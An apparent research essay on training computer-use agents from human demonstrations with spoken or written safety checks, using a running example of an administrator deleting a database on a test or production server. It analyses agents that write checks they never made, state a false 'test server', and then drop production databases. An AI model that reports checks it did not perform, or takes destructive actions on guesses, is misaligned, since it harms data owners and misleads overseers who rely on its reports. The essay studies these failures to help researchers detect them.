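Pilots also often miss calls. One pilot should say "one thousand to go" shortly before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, but Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time. Often they made it only after an automatic chime reminded them. A silent pilot may still have been watching the altimeter, and the right words on a recording may have come from a pilot who was prompted by the chime and had not been watching.

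### Which thoughts people can report

Whether an operator can call a check depends partly on whether they are aware of making it. In the standard account, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, which are in short-term memory. Saying a thought that is already in words, like a number someone is repeating silently, does not change the thinking. Putting an image into words takes longer but leaves the course of the thinking the same. Being asked for a reason can change what a person thinks next, because they may have to work one out.

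Ericsson and Simon added that practised steps can run without passing through short-term memory, which leaves the person nothing to report. An administrator in their first week reads the machine's name in the prompt deliberately and could easily say so. After ten years, the same person may take in the name without conscious thought unless it is wrong. If operators simply say whatever comes to mind, the most experienced may therefore leave out the checks that make them worth recording.

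Nisbett and Wilson had raised a more basic doubt in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), concluding that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory and mistake it for a memory. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

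Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies asked people afterwards why they had done something. People may never have noticed the cause, in which case they had to guess. Such studies are weak evidence about whether people can report what they are looking at now. The reply seems right as far as it goes. In a call, "The prompt reads test-2" reports something the administrator can see, while "I'm being careful because the two databases have the same name" is a theory about their own behaviour, which may be wrong even if they believe it. A rule that administrators must say how they know which machine they are on should therefore require the evidence in view, not their motives.

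Studies of surgeons suggest that experts leave out many decisions when they describe a procedure unprompted. The three surgeons who taught the emergency airway procedure left out most of them. Clark, Pugh and colleagues report in *The use of cognitive task analysis to improve instructional descriptions of procedures* (2012) that trauma surgeons who described how to place a temporary tube in a damaged artery without structured questioning left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Both studies used small groups and measured descriptions of a whole procedure. A call about one named item at the moment of acting should omit much less.

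But somebody has to decide which items to name. If the people writing a rule ask experienced administrators what they check before deleting a database, the answers will probably omit a good deal, for the same reason the surgeons' did. Every demonstrator could then follow the rule perfectly, and the recordings would still lack the checks that nobody listed.

### How the requirement to speak changes the work

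Having to report what they are doing may also change how people work, an effect psychologists call reactivity. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud, or saying whatever they were thinking, made practically no difference to how well people did (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than those who worked silently. Speaking of any kind tended to slow people down.

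A classic 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from one peg to another. Schoolboys who had to give a reason for every move made far fewer unnecessary moves than those who did not. Having to find a reason seems to have made them plan.

A required call is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud. An administrator who must state which machine they are on, and what shows it, has to pay attention to something they might otherwise have overlooked. The findings of Fox and colleagues therefore suggest that the rule will change the work, probably for the better. Someone collecting recordings to train a careful agent should welcome this, because an administrator who looks at the prompt only because the rule requires it can still notice a wrong name and stop.

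The benefit may not last, because repetition makes a call quick and easy to give but also lets people give it without thinking. An administrator who says "prompt reads test-2" every day for months is in much the same position as the first officer who answered "fifteen fifteen green light", or as a user who approves every prompt. Participants in the experiments usually met a task for the first time and worked on it for about an hour, so Fox and colleagues' results are good evidence about the first week of a recording project but weak evidence about the sixth month.

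Calling one check aloud can also make a person miss others, much as calling colours aloud made people worse at remembering earlier colours in the Japanese railway experiment. An administrator composing a call about the server's name may overlook an odd file path in the command. Recordings would then show more of the listed checks and fewer of the others, and the loss would be hard to notice because nobody calls the unlisted checks aloud.

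Reactivity is harmful when the purpose is to record ordinary practice. A company might want to know how often its administrators look at the prompt before deleting something, or which clues experienced staff rely on. It can't learn either from recordings made under a rule that requires administrators to look, because those recordings show how people work when they must account for themselves. Plain think-aloud would disturb the work less, but it would miss the practised glances that never become conscious thoughts.

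## What a model loses when checks are not recorded

A company that wants to train a careful agent can accept that required calls change how administrators work. It still needs a reason to expect the calls to help the model. The argument for recording them has five steps:

1. A skilled operator acts partly on things that the recording does not contain.
2. A model trained on the recording learns how operators act on average, across everything they might have seen.
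3. If the dangerous case is rare, the average operator goes ahead.
4. A required call puts what the operator saw into the recording.
5. A model trained on recordings with calls will therefore act on what the operator saw.

The conclusion does not follow even if the premises are true, because the training data contains the operator's calls, but the model has to write its own when it does the work.

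### Learning from commands alone

Let x be the recorded situation, meaning what is on the screen and what has happened so far, and let c be what the administrator's glance revealed. The administrator acts on both. A model that has only x learns

P(run | x) = Σ P(c | x) P(run | x, c)

where the sum covers every possible value of c. The model's probability of running the command is the administrator's probability for each thing the glance might reveal, weighted by how often the glance reveals it.

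Take 1,000 sessions in which an administrator is about to drop a database. The prompt doesn't show the machine's name, so the screen looks the same every time, but a sticker on the monitor identifies the server. In 980 sessions it is a test server, and the administrator runs the command. In the other 20 it is a production server, and the administrator stops. The model learns

P(run | x) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

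on both kinds of server, because it cannot tell them apart. If it took over the same 1,000 jobs, it would on average delete 19.6 of the 20 production databases and refuse to delete 19.6 test databases for no reason. It would stop as often as the administrator did, but at random. If developers set it to always take the most probable action, it would delete all 20.

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved the general result, which they call policy averaging. It explains why the robot that learned from better-informed operators chose the correct arm only about half the time.

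The average can also be worse than what a sensible person would do with the same information. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, a student faces four doors. One has a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the student could find by trial and error. Of the other three, one has a reward of 2 and two have a reward of −2. The teacher knows which door is best and always opens it. The student learns to pick one of the three doors without a code at random and scores −0.67 on average, although it could have scored 1 by working out the code. Similarly, an administrator who did not know the server would look it up, but every administrator in the recordings already knew it.

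More recordings of the same kind do not solve this. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that when a language model copies a teacher that has extra information, part of the training loss remains however well the model learns. Asking the expert again doesn't help either. In DAgger, a standard method, the expert labels situations the student reaches on its own. *RAIL* (2026) points out that if the same better-informed expert labels them, identical observations still come with contradictory actions.

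*PAST* (2026) describes an extreme case. A string of ones and zeros passes a test only if all its digits are the same. The teacher has a hidden digit and writes it in every position, so it always passes. The student can't see the digit, so the teacher's guidance averages out to 50–50 between one and zero at each position. The student was already guessing at those odds, so training changes nothing. With ten digits, the student passes about once in 500 attempts.

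### Discarding the stopped sessions

If developers discard the 20 stopped sessions as failures, P(run | x) rises to 1. They could easily do so by accident. *TRACE* (2026), which trained an agent to find causes by querying a database, kept only the teacher's attempts that reached the known right answer. Wang and colleagues rejected desktop tasks with fewer than five steps. An administrator who looks at the server, stops and closes the terminal may need only two or three, so a similar minimum could exclude the session. They also excluded from training any step that a model had judged incorrect or redundant.

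These filters make sense because neither project set out to teach caution with destructive commands. The loss can be avoided if the administrator stops, connects to the test server and finishes the job there, because the session then ends in success and a filter on outcomes will keep it.

### Adding the call

Now suppose a rule requires the administrator to type "test server" or "production server" before deciding, and the administrator always does so truthfully. The model learns which call to write in a given situation, and it learns to run the command after "test server" and to stop after "production server". If somebody else supplied a truthful call, the model would make no mistakes.

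When the model is deployed, nobody supplies the call. The model has to write it, and if nothing on its screen shows the server, it writes "test server" 98% of the time. It then runs the command, so the overall probability is again

P(run | x) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

The model still deletes 19.6 of the 20 production databases. The record is more misleading than before, because each of those deletions comes with a written statement that the server was a test server.

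Reasoning that developers add afterwards has the same limit. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes demonstrations that consist of the task, screenshots, keyboard and mouse actions, and their results. The people recorded did not explain each step, so a model later wrote the reasoning from the preceding steps, the current screen and the recorded action. If the sticker appears in none of these, the model's only basis for writing "this is a test server" is that the administrator went ahead.

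### Taking one's own output as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse what happens after a model makes such a guess. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without information about the prize's location, picks a box at random, as the averaging formula predicts. But in its training data the chosen box always contained the prize. After picking box 1, the model therefore assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

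In the database example, the two probabilities are

P(production | the administrator wrote "test server") = 0

P(production | the model wrote "test server" by guessing) = 0.02

The model behaves as if the first applied. If it later has to decide whether to back up the database before deleting it, it will treat its guess as fact.

The correct calculation treats the model's output as an intervention, something the model did to the world, rather than as evidence of what an expert knew. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Their example is a gambling task in which one of five options pays best. Models that treated their own choices as evidence tended to repeat them and often settled on the wrong option, while the others explored more and found the best one. They show only three runs of each, so the example illustrates the mathematics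 but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar task at more length. In some settings the imitator kept its first choice even after 2,000 rounds of feedback, and so did no better than chance. Learners that had practised in the environment during training recovered, because they had learned from the effects of their own choices. But this works only when the learner can recover from its mistakes, and an agent that drops a production database may get clear feedback only after the data is gone.

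Ortega and colleagues show that an expert who is available during training can correct self-delusion by demonstrating the right action in situations the model has created. A fixed set of recordings isn't enough, even if it includes every possible sequence of events, unless developers add assumptions about what the expert knew. But the problem largely disappears if the model's observations reveal the hidden fact.

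### Stated checks and evidence-gathering checks

A model's call can therefore be either a stated check, which nothing in the record supports, or an evidence-gathering check, which brings the relevant fact into the record from outside. For example, the model can run `hostname` on the server and read the result before deciding. The result is evidence because a production server would not print a test server's name, such as "test-2", whereas the model can write "test server" on any machine.

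If every demonstration includes `hostname` and its output, the model can easily learn to run the command, because the administrator always does. It must then learn what to do after each output. The table compares the four kinds of training data, assuming that nothing else on the screen identifies the server.

| Training data | Model runs the command on a test server | Model runs the command on a production server |
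|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 98% | 98% |
| Commands only, stopped sessions discarded | 100% | 100% |
| Commands and truthful calls | 98% | 98% |
| `hostname`, its output and commands | 100% | 0%, if the model learns to act on the output |

The last row also depends on keeping the stopped sessions. Without them, every `hostname` in the training data is followed by a deletion, so the model has no example of what to do when the output is "prod-1".

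Skilled administrators may not provide such demonstrations unprompted, because an administrator who can read the sticker has no reason to run `hostname`. Vuorio, Fellows and Lu (2024) note in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* that an expert who already sees everything does not demonstrate the information-gathering that a less informed learner needs.

Something similar happens when language models learn from answers written by a model that could see the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in a model's answers to maths problems. The model used 182.5 of these words per answer when it worked unaided and 8.8 when it had the full solution. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other.

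| Model | AIME 2024, a maths competition | MATH500, a set of maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Trained on answers written unaided | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Trained on answers written with the solution | 20.2% | 65.5% |

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) trained models on correct reasoning without expressions of uncertainty, and one model's AIME 2024 score fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. Robert and Qader (2026) point out in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the competition has only 30 questions, so the model went from five correct answers to one, which makes this weaker evidence than it looks. All the training answers were correct, so the drop must come from how the model reached them. It may not come from the missing words alone, because the answers written with the solution were also about a sixth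 as long as those written without it.

One way to get demonstrators to search is to hide the answer from them. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people steered a robot arm by camera to put a peg into a hole of matching shape. For some demonstrations, software masked the hole on the operator's screen, so the operator had to search for the right position, but the recordings kept the full image. After training on two shapes, the robot inserted two unfamiliar shapes in 20% and 17% of attempts when trained on demonstrations in which the operators could see the hole, and in 100% and 96% when trained on those in which they could not.

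The effect is large, but it was measured on only two test shapes. The robot could see the hole throughout, so it gained a way of searching rather than a missing fact. Zisselman and colleagues also obscured the whole image with noise. At the heaviest noise level, the operators succeeded in only 58% of their own attempts, and the robot did poorly too. The equivalent for administrators would be to remove the sticker and take the machine's name out of the prompt, so that they have to run `hostname` to do the job properly.

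Software can also gather the evidence. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent. In 43.9% of them, the agent issued at least one command based on a false assumption about its surroundings, such as that a file existed when it did not. The paper's program works out what a command needs and checks for it before the command runs. In a test on 2,508 commands, 94% of the program's warnings were correct, and agents that received a warning fixed about 95% of the faulty commands.

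This would not protect the production database. Dropping it requires only that the server is reachable and the database exists, and both are true. The agent is wrong about which server it is on, and the command doesn't include the server it thinks it is on. Even a guessed call could be useful here, because a program could compare it with the server's real name, as a confirmation prompt does when it asks for the name without showing it.

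### Evidence that the model does not use

Putting the server's name on the screen makes a correct decision possible, but the model may still rely on something else. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this causal misidentification. Their example is the brake lamp on a car's dashboard, which a model can mistake for a reason to brake. A hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the lamp, so the model connects the lamp with braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) relates causal misidentification to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

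More information can therefore make a model worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned to drive in a realistic video game. A model that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, but when it drove, it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely, but the result suggests that prediction tests are not enough for a model trained on calls. Such a model could accurately predict what administrators wrote in other recordings without reading the server's name.

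Copying the previous call is an obvious shortcut for a model that predicts recorded checks. Suppose an administrator works on test-2 all afternoon and writes "test-2" before each of ten deletions. After the first call, the model can predict the other nine by repeating the previous one. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller that can solve its training task exactly by copying an input, so more data cannot remove the shortcut. Copying the previous call would be just as exact if no administrator in the recordings changed servers partway through. It would fail in a situation like GitLab's, where the engineers were working on both db1 and db2.

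An evidence-gathering check can have the same problem. In the 1,000 sessions, a deletion follows `hostname` 98% of the time, so a model can predict the administrator's actions well by treating `hostname` as the first step of a deletion. De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which cue a model relies on by letting it act and scoring the results, or by asking an expert about situations chosen to separate the possible causes. For the database, that means changing the server's name while keeping everything else on the screen the same.

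### How little rare failures teach

Training gives the model only a weak incentive to read the name if nearly all the names are harmless. For each call, the training loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the words the administrator actually wrote. Measured in bits, it is −log₂ of that probability. A model that ignores the screen and gives "test server" a probability of 98% loses 0.03 bits in a test session and 5.64 bits in a production session. Its average loss per call is

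0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.14 bits

A model that always reads the name correctly has almost no loss, so learning to read it can reduce the loss by at most 0.14 bits per call. If half the sessions were on production servers, a model that guessed would have a loss of 1 bit per call, about seven times as much.

When the screen does not show the server, the model can't avoid the 0.14-bit loss, which Hossain and colleagues proved irreducible. The loss equals the conditional mutual information, which here is the average amount of information the server's identity adds about the administrator's next words, given what is already on the screen.

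These figures describe a model that learns about servers only from the recordings. A large language model has probably learned what "prod-1" means from earlier training on text about production servers, so 20 examples of stopping may be enough. But that training data may also include many careless deletions, and a score of 98% on recorded calls would not show whether the model's decisions depend on the server's name.

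Developers can strengthen the incentive with seeded faults, which in this example are sessions they deliberately start on the wrong server. This works only if the record also contains the evidence. Without it, a model trained on equal numbers of test and production sessions would still delete half the production databases and refuse half the legitimate jobs.

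## Training data that include narration or reasoning

Several developers have trained models on demonstrations that contain words as well as actions. Some recorded what people said while they worked. Others had a program or a language model write the reasoning, usually after the person had finished. None of the projects described here required people to say safety checks aloud and then trained a model on the recordings, so their results are only indirect evidence about required calls.

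### People who spoke while they worked

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describes an agent that operates a computer through the screen. Much of the available training data showed what people did but not why, and models trained only on such data tended to copy the actions without learning the logic behind them. ByteDance first tried adding the reasoning to finished recordings, but this "proved ineffective" because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. ByteDance then had people think aloud as they worked.

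The recording software ran in the background on people's own computers and matched their speech to their clicks and keystrokes. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices worked out unfamiliar ones by trial and error. Novices probably say more of their checks aloud, but experts' checks are more worth copying.

ByteDance used these recordings in continual pre-training, a stage of broad training before supervised fine-tuning. Data about operating computers made up only a small part of that stage. The finished agent completed 47.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, but that score reflects all of its training and doesn't show what the narration contributed. ByteDance judged that the reasoning added in its first attempt did not match people's real thoughts, but that doesn't establish whether a model could learn from it.

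Thinking aloud can also leave out details that a required call would include. An administrator thinking aloud might say "now I'll drop the old customer database" without naming the server, because no rule requires it. The OPeRA dataset (2025) includes reasons that people were asked to give as they shopped online, but a reason for choosing a product is not a check.

Wayve, a British company that develops self-driving cars, recorded its expert drivers commenting as they drove. According to its 2023 announcement on Business Wire, it used the recordings to train LINGO-1, a model that explains driving decisions and answers questions about road scenes. Such commentary can include checks that usually go unspoken. For example, a driver who says "nothing behind me" reports a glance at the mirror that a forward-facing camera would miss.

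The Decoder reports that LINGO-1's training data combined images, speech and driving actions from London, and that Wayve put the model's accuracy at 60% of human drivers' accuracy. This figure doesn't measure whether commentary makes a model drive better, because LINGO-1 was what Safe Car News describes as an "open-loop driving commentator", whose output had no effect on the car. Its successor, LINGO-2, predicts a path for the car and comments on its decisions, and Wayve tested it in a simulator and on public roads. Wayve intended LINGO-2 to show the potential of linking explanations to decisions.

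*SimLingo* (2025), by a team that included an intern at Wayve, describes a later model that drives using only cameras and also handles language tasks. The model won a 2024 competition in the CARLA driving simulator. The win shows that one model can do both jobs well, but not that learning to talk about driving improved its driving.

Processing large amounts of speech is no longer a serious obstacle. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people thinking aloud while they played the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers to make 24. Software transcribed the speech and turned each transcript into a map of the steps the person had tried. Its maps agreed moderately well with those made by human coders. Operators' calls should be easier to process because a rule can fix their wording.

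### Thoughts translated from a program

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) proposed training agents on people who think aloud while acting, for example in YouTube videos with transcripts, but tested the idea on machine-generated thoughts. Their experiment used BabyAI, a simulated set of rooms in which an agent sees only a few squares ahead and follows instructions such as fetching an object or opening a door. A hand-written program can solve these tasks. Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate the program's internal states into English thoughts, such as "open red door to explore", and generated a million demonstrations.

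Their agent has one part that writes a thought and another that chooses an action after reading it. Training minimises the sum, over all steps, of

−2 log P(thought | task, observations, earlier thoughts) − log P(action | task, observations, thought)

The first term penalises the agent for writing a different thought from the one in the data, and the second for choosing a different action. Ordinary imitation learning has only the second term.

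The agent trained on thoughts learned faster than one trained only on actions and finished with a higher success rate. It also beat an agent of almost the same design that was not trained on the thoughts, so its larger size does not explain its advantage over the actions-only agent. Both differences were statistically significant at the end of training (p = 0.008, about the lowest value this test can give with five runs of each agent). The advantage over the actions-only agent grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks.

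Hu and Clune's result is good evidence that accurate thoughts can help. Apart from a little random noise that they added, each thought came from the same internal state that produced the program's next action. Unlike a pilot or an administrator, the program could not report having done a check it had skipped.

Hu and Clune also ran into the problem from the database example in practice, where the training data supplies the call but the deployed model has to write its own. At first they always gave the agent the correct thought during training. It did well there but often failed in testing, switching back and forth between wrong plans without trying anything new. It had never practised recovering from a wrong thought. Performance improved greatly when they gradually replaced the supplied thoughts with the agent's own during training.

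When the agent also received the program's thoughts during testing, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest tasks. It could easily act on a correct thought, and the errors it made when writing its own thoughts came mostly from writing the wrong one.

### How models reconstruct reasoning

Developers of desktop agents now often use reconstructed reasoning, which a language model writes afterwards to fit a person's recorded actions. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the steps:

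1. A "reflector" compares the screenshots before and after an action and judges whether the action was correct and necessary.
2. A "generator" receives the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the recorded action, and writes the reasoning that could have led to it. For a click, it also sees a red marker on the spot and an enlarged image of the area.
3. The reflector checks that the reasoning fits the screenshot and the action.
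4. A "summarizer" makes vague goals more precise and scores the whole demonstration.

The generator therefore receives the person's action before it writes the reasoning for it. Wang and colleagues avoid a similar leak in the screenshots. For each click, they use a frame from before the mouse began to move, so that the cursor's position doesn't give away the target. They can't withhold the action in the same way when generating the reasoning, because the generator needs the action to explain it.

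Other developers use variations of this method. *ScaleCUA* (2025) describes using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to write the reasoning. *Qwen-CUA* reports keeping only reasoning that was consistent with the screen and the person's action. According to *UI-Mate* (2026), Tencent uses a model to add reasoning to human recordings without changing the recorded actions, working from the same history that the agent would have. Tencent then rejects reasoning that does not match the action or that leaks information from the annotations. This should catch reasoning that openly relies on the recorded answer, but a plausible false reason could still pass.

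Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, trained models to recognise presenters' clicks, typing and other actions, and extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reconstructed the thinking behind each step in four to eight first-person sentences, using the action, screenshots from before and after it, and what the presenter said from a minute before to a minute after.

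The presenter's words influence the result, but GPT-5 can also use what the presenter learned later. Lu and colleagues told it to treat speech as a "weak hint", to prefer the screen when the two conflict, to include what the person expects "to verify or do next", and to avoid hedging. The resulting text may state an expectation the presenter never had, or sound more certain than the presenter was.

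These instructions are sensible for tutorials, in which presenters chat and misspeak, but they would be harmful for required calls. If an administrator says "test server" while the prompt reads "prod-1", the mismatch shows that the administrator either did not look at the prompt or misread it. A model that follows the screen text over the speech would record "prod-1" as the administrator's words, removing the mismatch from the data.

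The method also misses many of the actions themselves. On test videos, the detector found 76% of clicks and 64% of typing, but only 8% of individual key presses, which barely change the picture. It could therefore miss an administrator pressing Enter to run a command.

### What the added text does for scores

Wang and colleagues first trained a model on about 27,000 demonstrations without reasoning text, and it completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. A model trained on about the same number of demonstrations with their full method, which added reasoning text, completed 18.5%. The full method also changed how much history the model saw and added other kinds of training data, so the reasoning text does not account for the whole gain.

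Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *DYNA-THINK*, isolated the effect of reasoning text more cleanly. They collected successful attempts at computer tasks by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and trained a smaller model on them with all of R1's reasoning, none of it, or only the parts related to the action R1 took. R1 generated this reasoning before acting, so it was not reconstructed afterwards, although GPT-4o trimmed it for the last version.

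| Change to the training text | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: short reasoning replaced by longer reasoning that reflects on errors | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| Wang and colleagues: one format of reasoning replaced by a mixture of three | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| Yu and colleagues: R1's full reasoning added to its actions | 17.1% | 20.9% |
| Yu and colleagues: full reasoning cut to the parts related to the action | 20.9% | 22.6% |

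Every change helped, but the gains were modest. An increase from 11.5% to 15.3% is about 14 more tasks out of 369. Wang and colleagues also found that tiny differences in the starting state, such as the date, could change whether an agent succeeded. Yu and colleagues used 174 tasks and ran each model three times, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. None of the comparisons includes reasoning that people spoke aloud.

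Lu and colleagues' results are even weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning text. Training on the videos before fine-tuning raised the success rate from 9.3% to 14.1% when the agent could take 20 steps, and to 15.8% when it could take 50. But the training also included more than a million actions, and the comparison does not separate their effect from that of the written thoughts.

All these agents are weak by current standards. In August 2026 *Qwen-CUA* reported 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, and Tencent reported 77.0% for UI-Mate. Both agents used reconstructed reasoning, so it is compatible with strong performance. But both also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and UI-Mate's training included demonstrations without reasoning. The scores therefore don't show how much reconstructed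 reasoning still contributes.

Yu and colleagues also report that training on long reasoning that included material unrelated to the final action lowered performance in a preliminary study, but they give no figures. The last row of the table supports this less strongly, because they regard 20.9% and 22.6% as similar. Trimming had a clearer effect on length, as the agent wrote about half as much text for the same success. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an agent that scored 17.6% when it described the screen before reasoning and 18.5% when it didn't. They noticed that the descriptions often focused on details irrelevant to the task.

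This favours calls that name only what the decision depends on, such as "Prompt reads test-2" before an administrator deletes a database. Requiring administrators to narrate everything on the screen would produce much more text and might teach the model less.

### The database example

As before, let x be the recorded situation and c what the administrator's glance revealed. Let a be the recorded action, x′ the screen afterwards, and r the reasoning that a model writes. The model never sees c, so

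P(r | x, a, x′, c) = P(r | x, a, x′)

If two recordings show the same screens and the same action, the model is equally likely to write any given reasoning for both, even if one administrator looked at the server's name and the other did not. Reconstructed reasoning can add the model's own knowledge, such as that "prod-1" probably means a production server, but no information about the person that the recording lacks.

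The table gives four possible sessions in which the prompt shows the machine's name. The reasoning is invented for illustration, and the last column is a judgement about filters like those of Wang and colleagues.

| What the administrator did | What a model might write | Would the filters reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read "test-2" and dropped the database | "The prompt shows test-2, so I can drop the database." | No |
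| Dropped the database on test-2 without looking | "The prompt shows test-2, so I can drop the database." | No |
| Read "prod-1" and closed the terminal | "I have finished here, so I'll close the terminal." | Probably not |
| Dropped the database on prod-1 without looking | "I need to remove this database, so I'll run the command." | Only if the model notices the mistake |

In the second session the model adds a check the administrator never made. If administrators skip the glance in 5% of 980 sessions on a test server, the data will contain 49 invented checks that look exactly like the 931 real ones. That would ruin a study of how often administrators look, but it may do little harm in training. The invented sentence is true, and it connects the server's name to the right decision. The agent might even learn to be more careful than the administrator.

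The third session is more damaging because the model misses a check that the administrator did make. This is one of the rare sessions that could teach an agent to stop, but the reasoning gives the wrong explanation for stopping. A capable model might guess the real reason from "prod-1" in the prompt, but a call such as "prod-1, stopping" would make that reason explicit.

In the fourth session, the model has to justify a mistake. The reflector may detect the mistake if the stated goal mentions the test server. If the goal is only "remove the old database", the screen looks correct afterwards because PostgreSQL reports success. A summarizer that used the recorded actions to make this goal more precise could change it to "remove the database from prod-1", which would make the mistake look intentional.

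In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how well AI models can infer what a person is doing from the screen alone. They asked 54 novices to think aloud while using programs such as Photoshop and Excel, and recorded 67.5 hours of this work. They then used both the speech and the video to assign short segments to one of nine states, including frustration, exploring options and pausing to review the work. Models given only the video identified the state correctly 44.6% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

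That result covers all nine states, so it does not show how well models recognise a pause for review in particular. Newer models may also do better. But an administrator's glance before pressing Enter is shorter than most of these pauses and changes nothing on the screen.

### The case for reconstructed reasoning

The most obvious argument against having people explain each step as they work is the time it would take. Wang and colleagues' 22,625 tasks average 18.6 steps each, or about 420,000 steps in total. If each explanation took ten seconds, the explanations alone would take nearly 1,200 hours. Speaking would also slow the work down, and some people would explain their steps badly. The argument is weaker against required calls, which would apply only to destructive commands, a small fraction of the steps.

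Reconstructed reasoning is also more uniform than people's narration, because people differ in how much they say and which details they mention. A model can explain every step in the same format, including steps an expert would pass over. Developers can also improve the model's instructions and regenerate the reasoning for the whole collection, whereas they cannot go back and record what people were thinking.

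Access to extra information does not always spoil the reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that models became much worse at maths after training on answers written with the solution in view, but Yu and colleagues had a better result with computer tasks. When their agent failed a task, they let it try again with a description of how the task would be graded. They then trained it on the successful attempts with the description removed, and it did better than an agent trained without such hints. This may be because the agent still had to carry out the task, so its reasoning had to work in practice and not merely lead to a known answer.

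Reconstructed reasoning is therefore a reasonable choice for ordinary desktop work. Its weakness matters most when a decision depends on something outside the recording, or when the recording contains the mistake the agent should avoid.

### Checks written from consequences

Models can also write checks without a human demonstrator. In another part of their study, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the result an agent expected from an action with the actual result, and write a criticism. They inserted the criticism into the agent's reasoning and trained the agent to produce it. In one example, an agent plans to copy a file into a folder, and the criticism reads "Wait, maybe we need to first ensure that 'dir1' exists".

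The agent trained on these criticisms succeeded in 26.6% of tasks, compared with 23.2% for one trained on the same successful attempts without them. On programs absent from the training data, the success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.6%. This is some evidence that written doubts can help an agent, though the scores do not measure whether it then looked for the folder.

The method works only if the mistake is visible on the next screen. A failed copy usually produces an error message, but PostgreSQL returns the same message whether an agent drops the production database or the test one, so a model comparing the screens would miss the mistake.

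*Qwen-CUA* reports using practice tasks that avoid this limitation. In some of them, the agent lacks a fact that only a simulated user knows, and the user reveals it only if asked. A program then inspects the final state of the computer, so the agent benefits from asking only if it leads to the right result. An equivalent exercise for administrators would put databases with the same name on two practice servers and check afterwards which one the agent had deleted.

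## Whether a trained model performs the checks it states

An agent trained on recorded calls will write its own calls. When it writes "prompt reads test-2", it may have read the name on the screen, or it may be repeating what administrators usually wrote before a deletion. Comparing the call with the facts will seldom show which it did, as with pilots' recorded answers. But an experimenter can rerun a model in the same situation with one fact changed, which is impossible with a pilot.

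### Changing the fact

Suppose an agent has to delete the old customer database on the test server, and the prompt shows the machine's name. The experimenter runs the task many times with "test-2" in the prompt and many times with "prod-1", keeping everything else the same. Two differences matter:

effect on the call = P(writes "test-2" | test-2) − P(writes "test-2" | prod-1)

effect on the action = P(deletes | test-2) − P(deletes | prod-1)

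Both measures equal 1 for an agent that always reads the name and acts on it, and 0 for an agent that has learned only the phrase, even if the phrase was correct in 98% of the recordings. The runs on prod-1 also show what kind of failure occurred.

| Call on prod-1 | Action on prod-1 | What the agent has probably learned |
|---|---|---|
| "prod-1" | Stops | To check |
| "prod-1" | Deletes | To report the name but not to act on it |
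| "test-2" | Deletes | The phrase |
| "test-2" | Stops | To act on the name but not to report it |

The experimenter can also test whether the agent uses its own call. The prompt still reads "test-2", but the experimenter replaces the agent's call with "prompt reads prod-1" before the agent acts. If the agent deletes the database anyway, the call had no influence on its decision. The agent may still have checked properly by reading the name directly from the screen.

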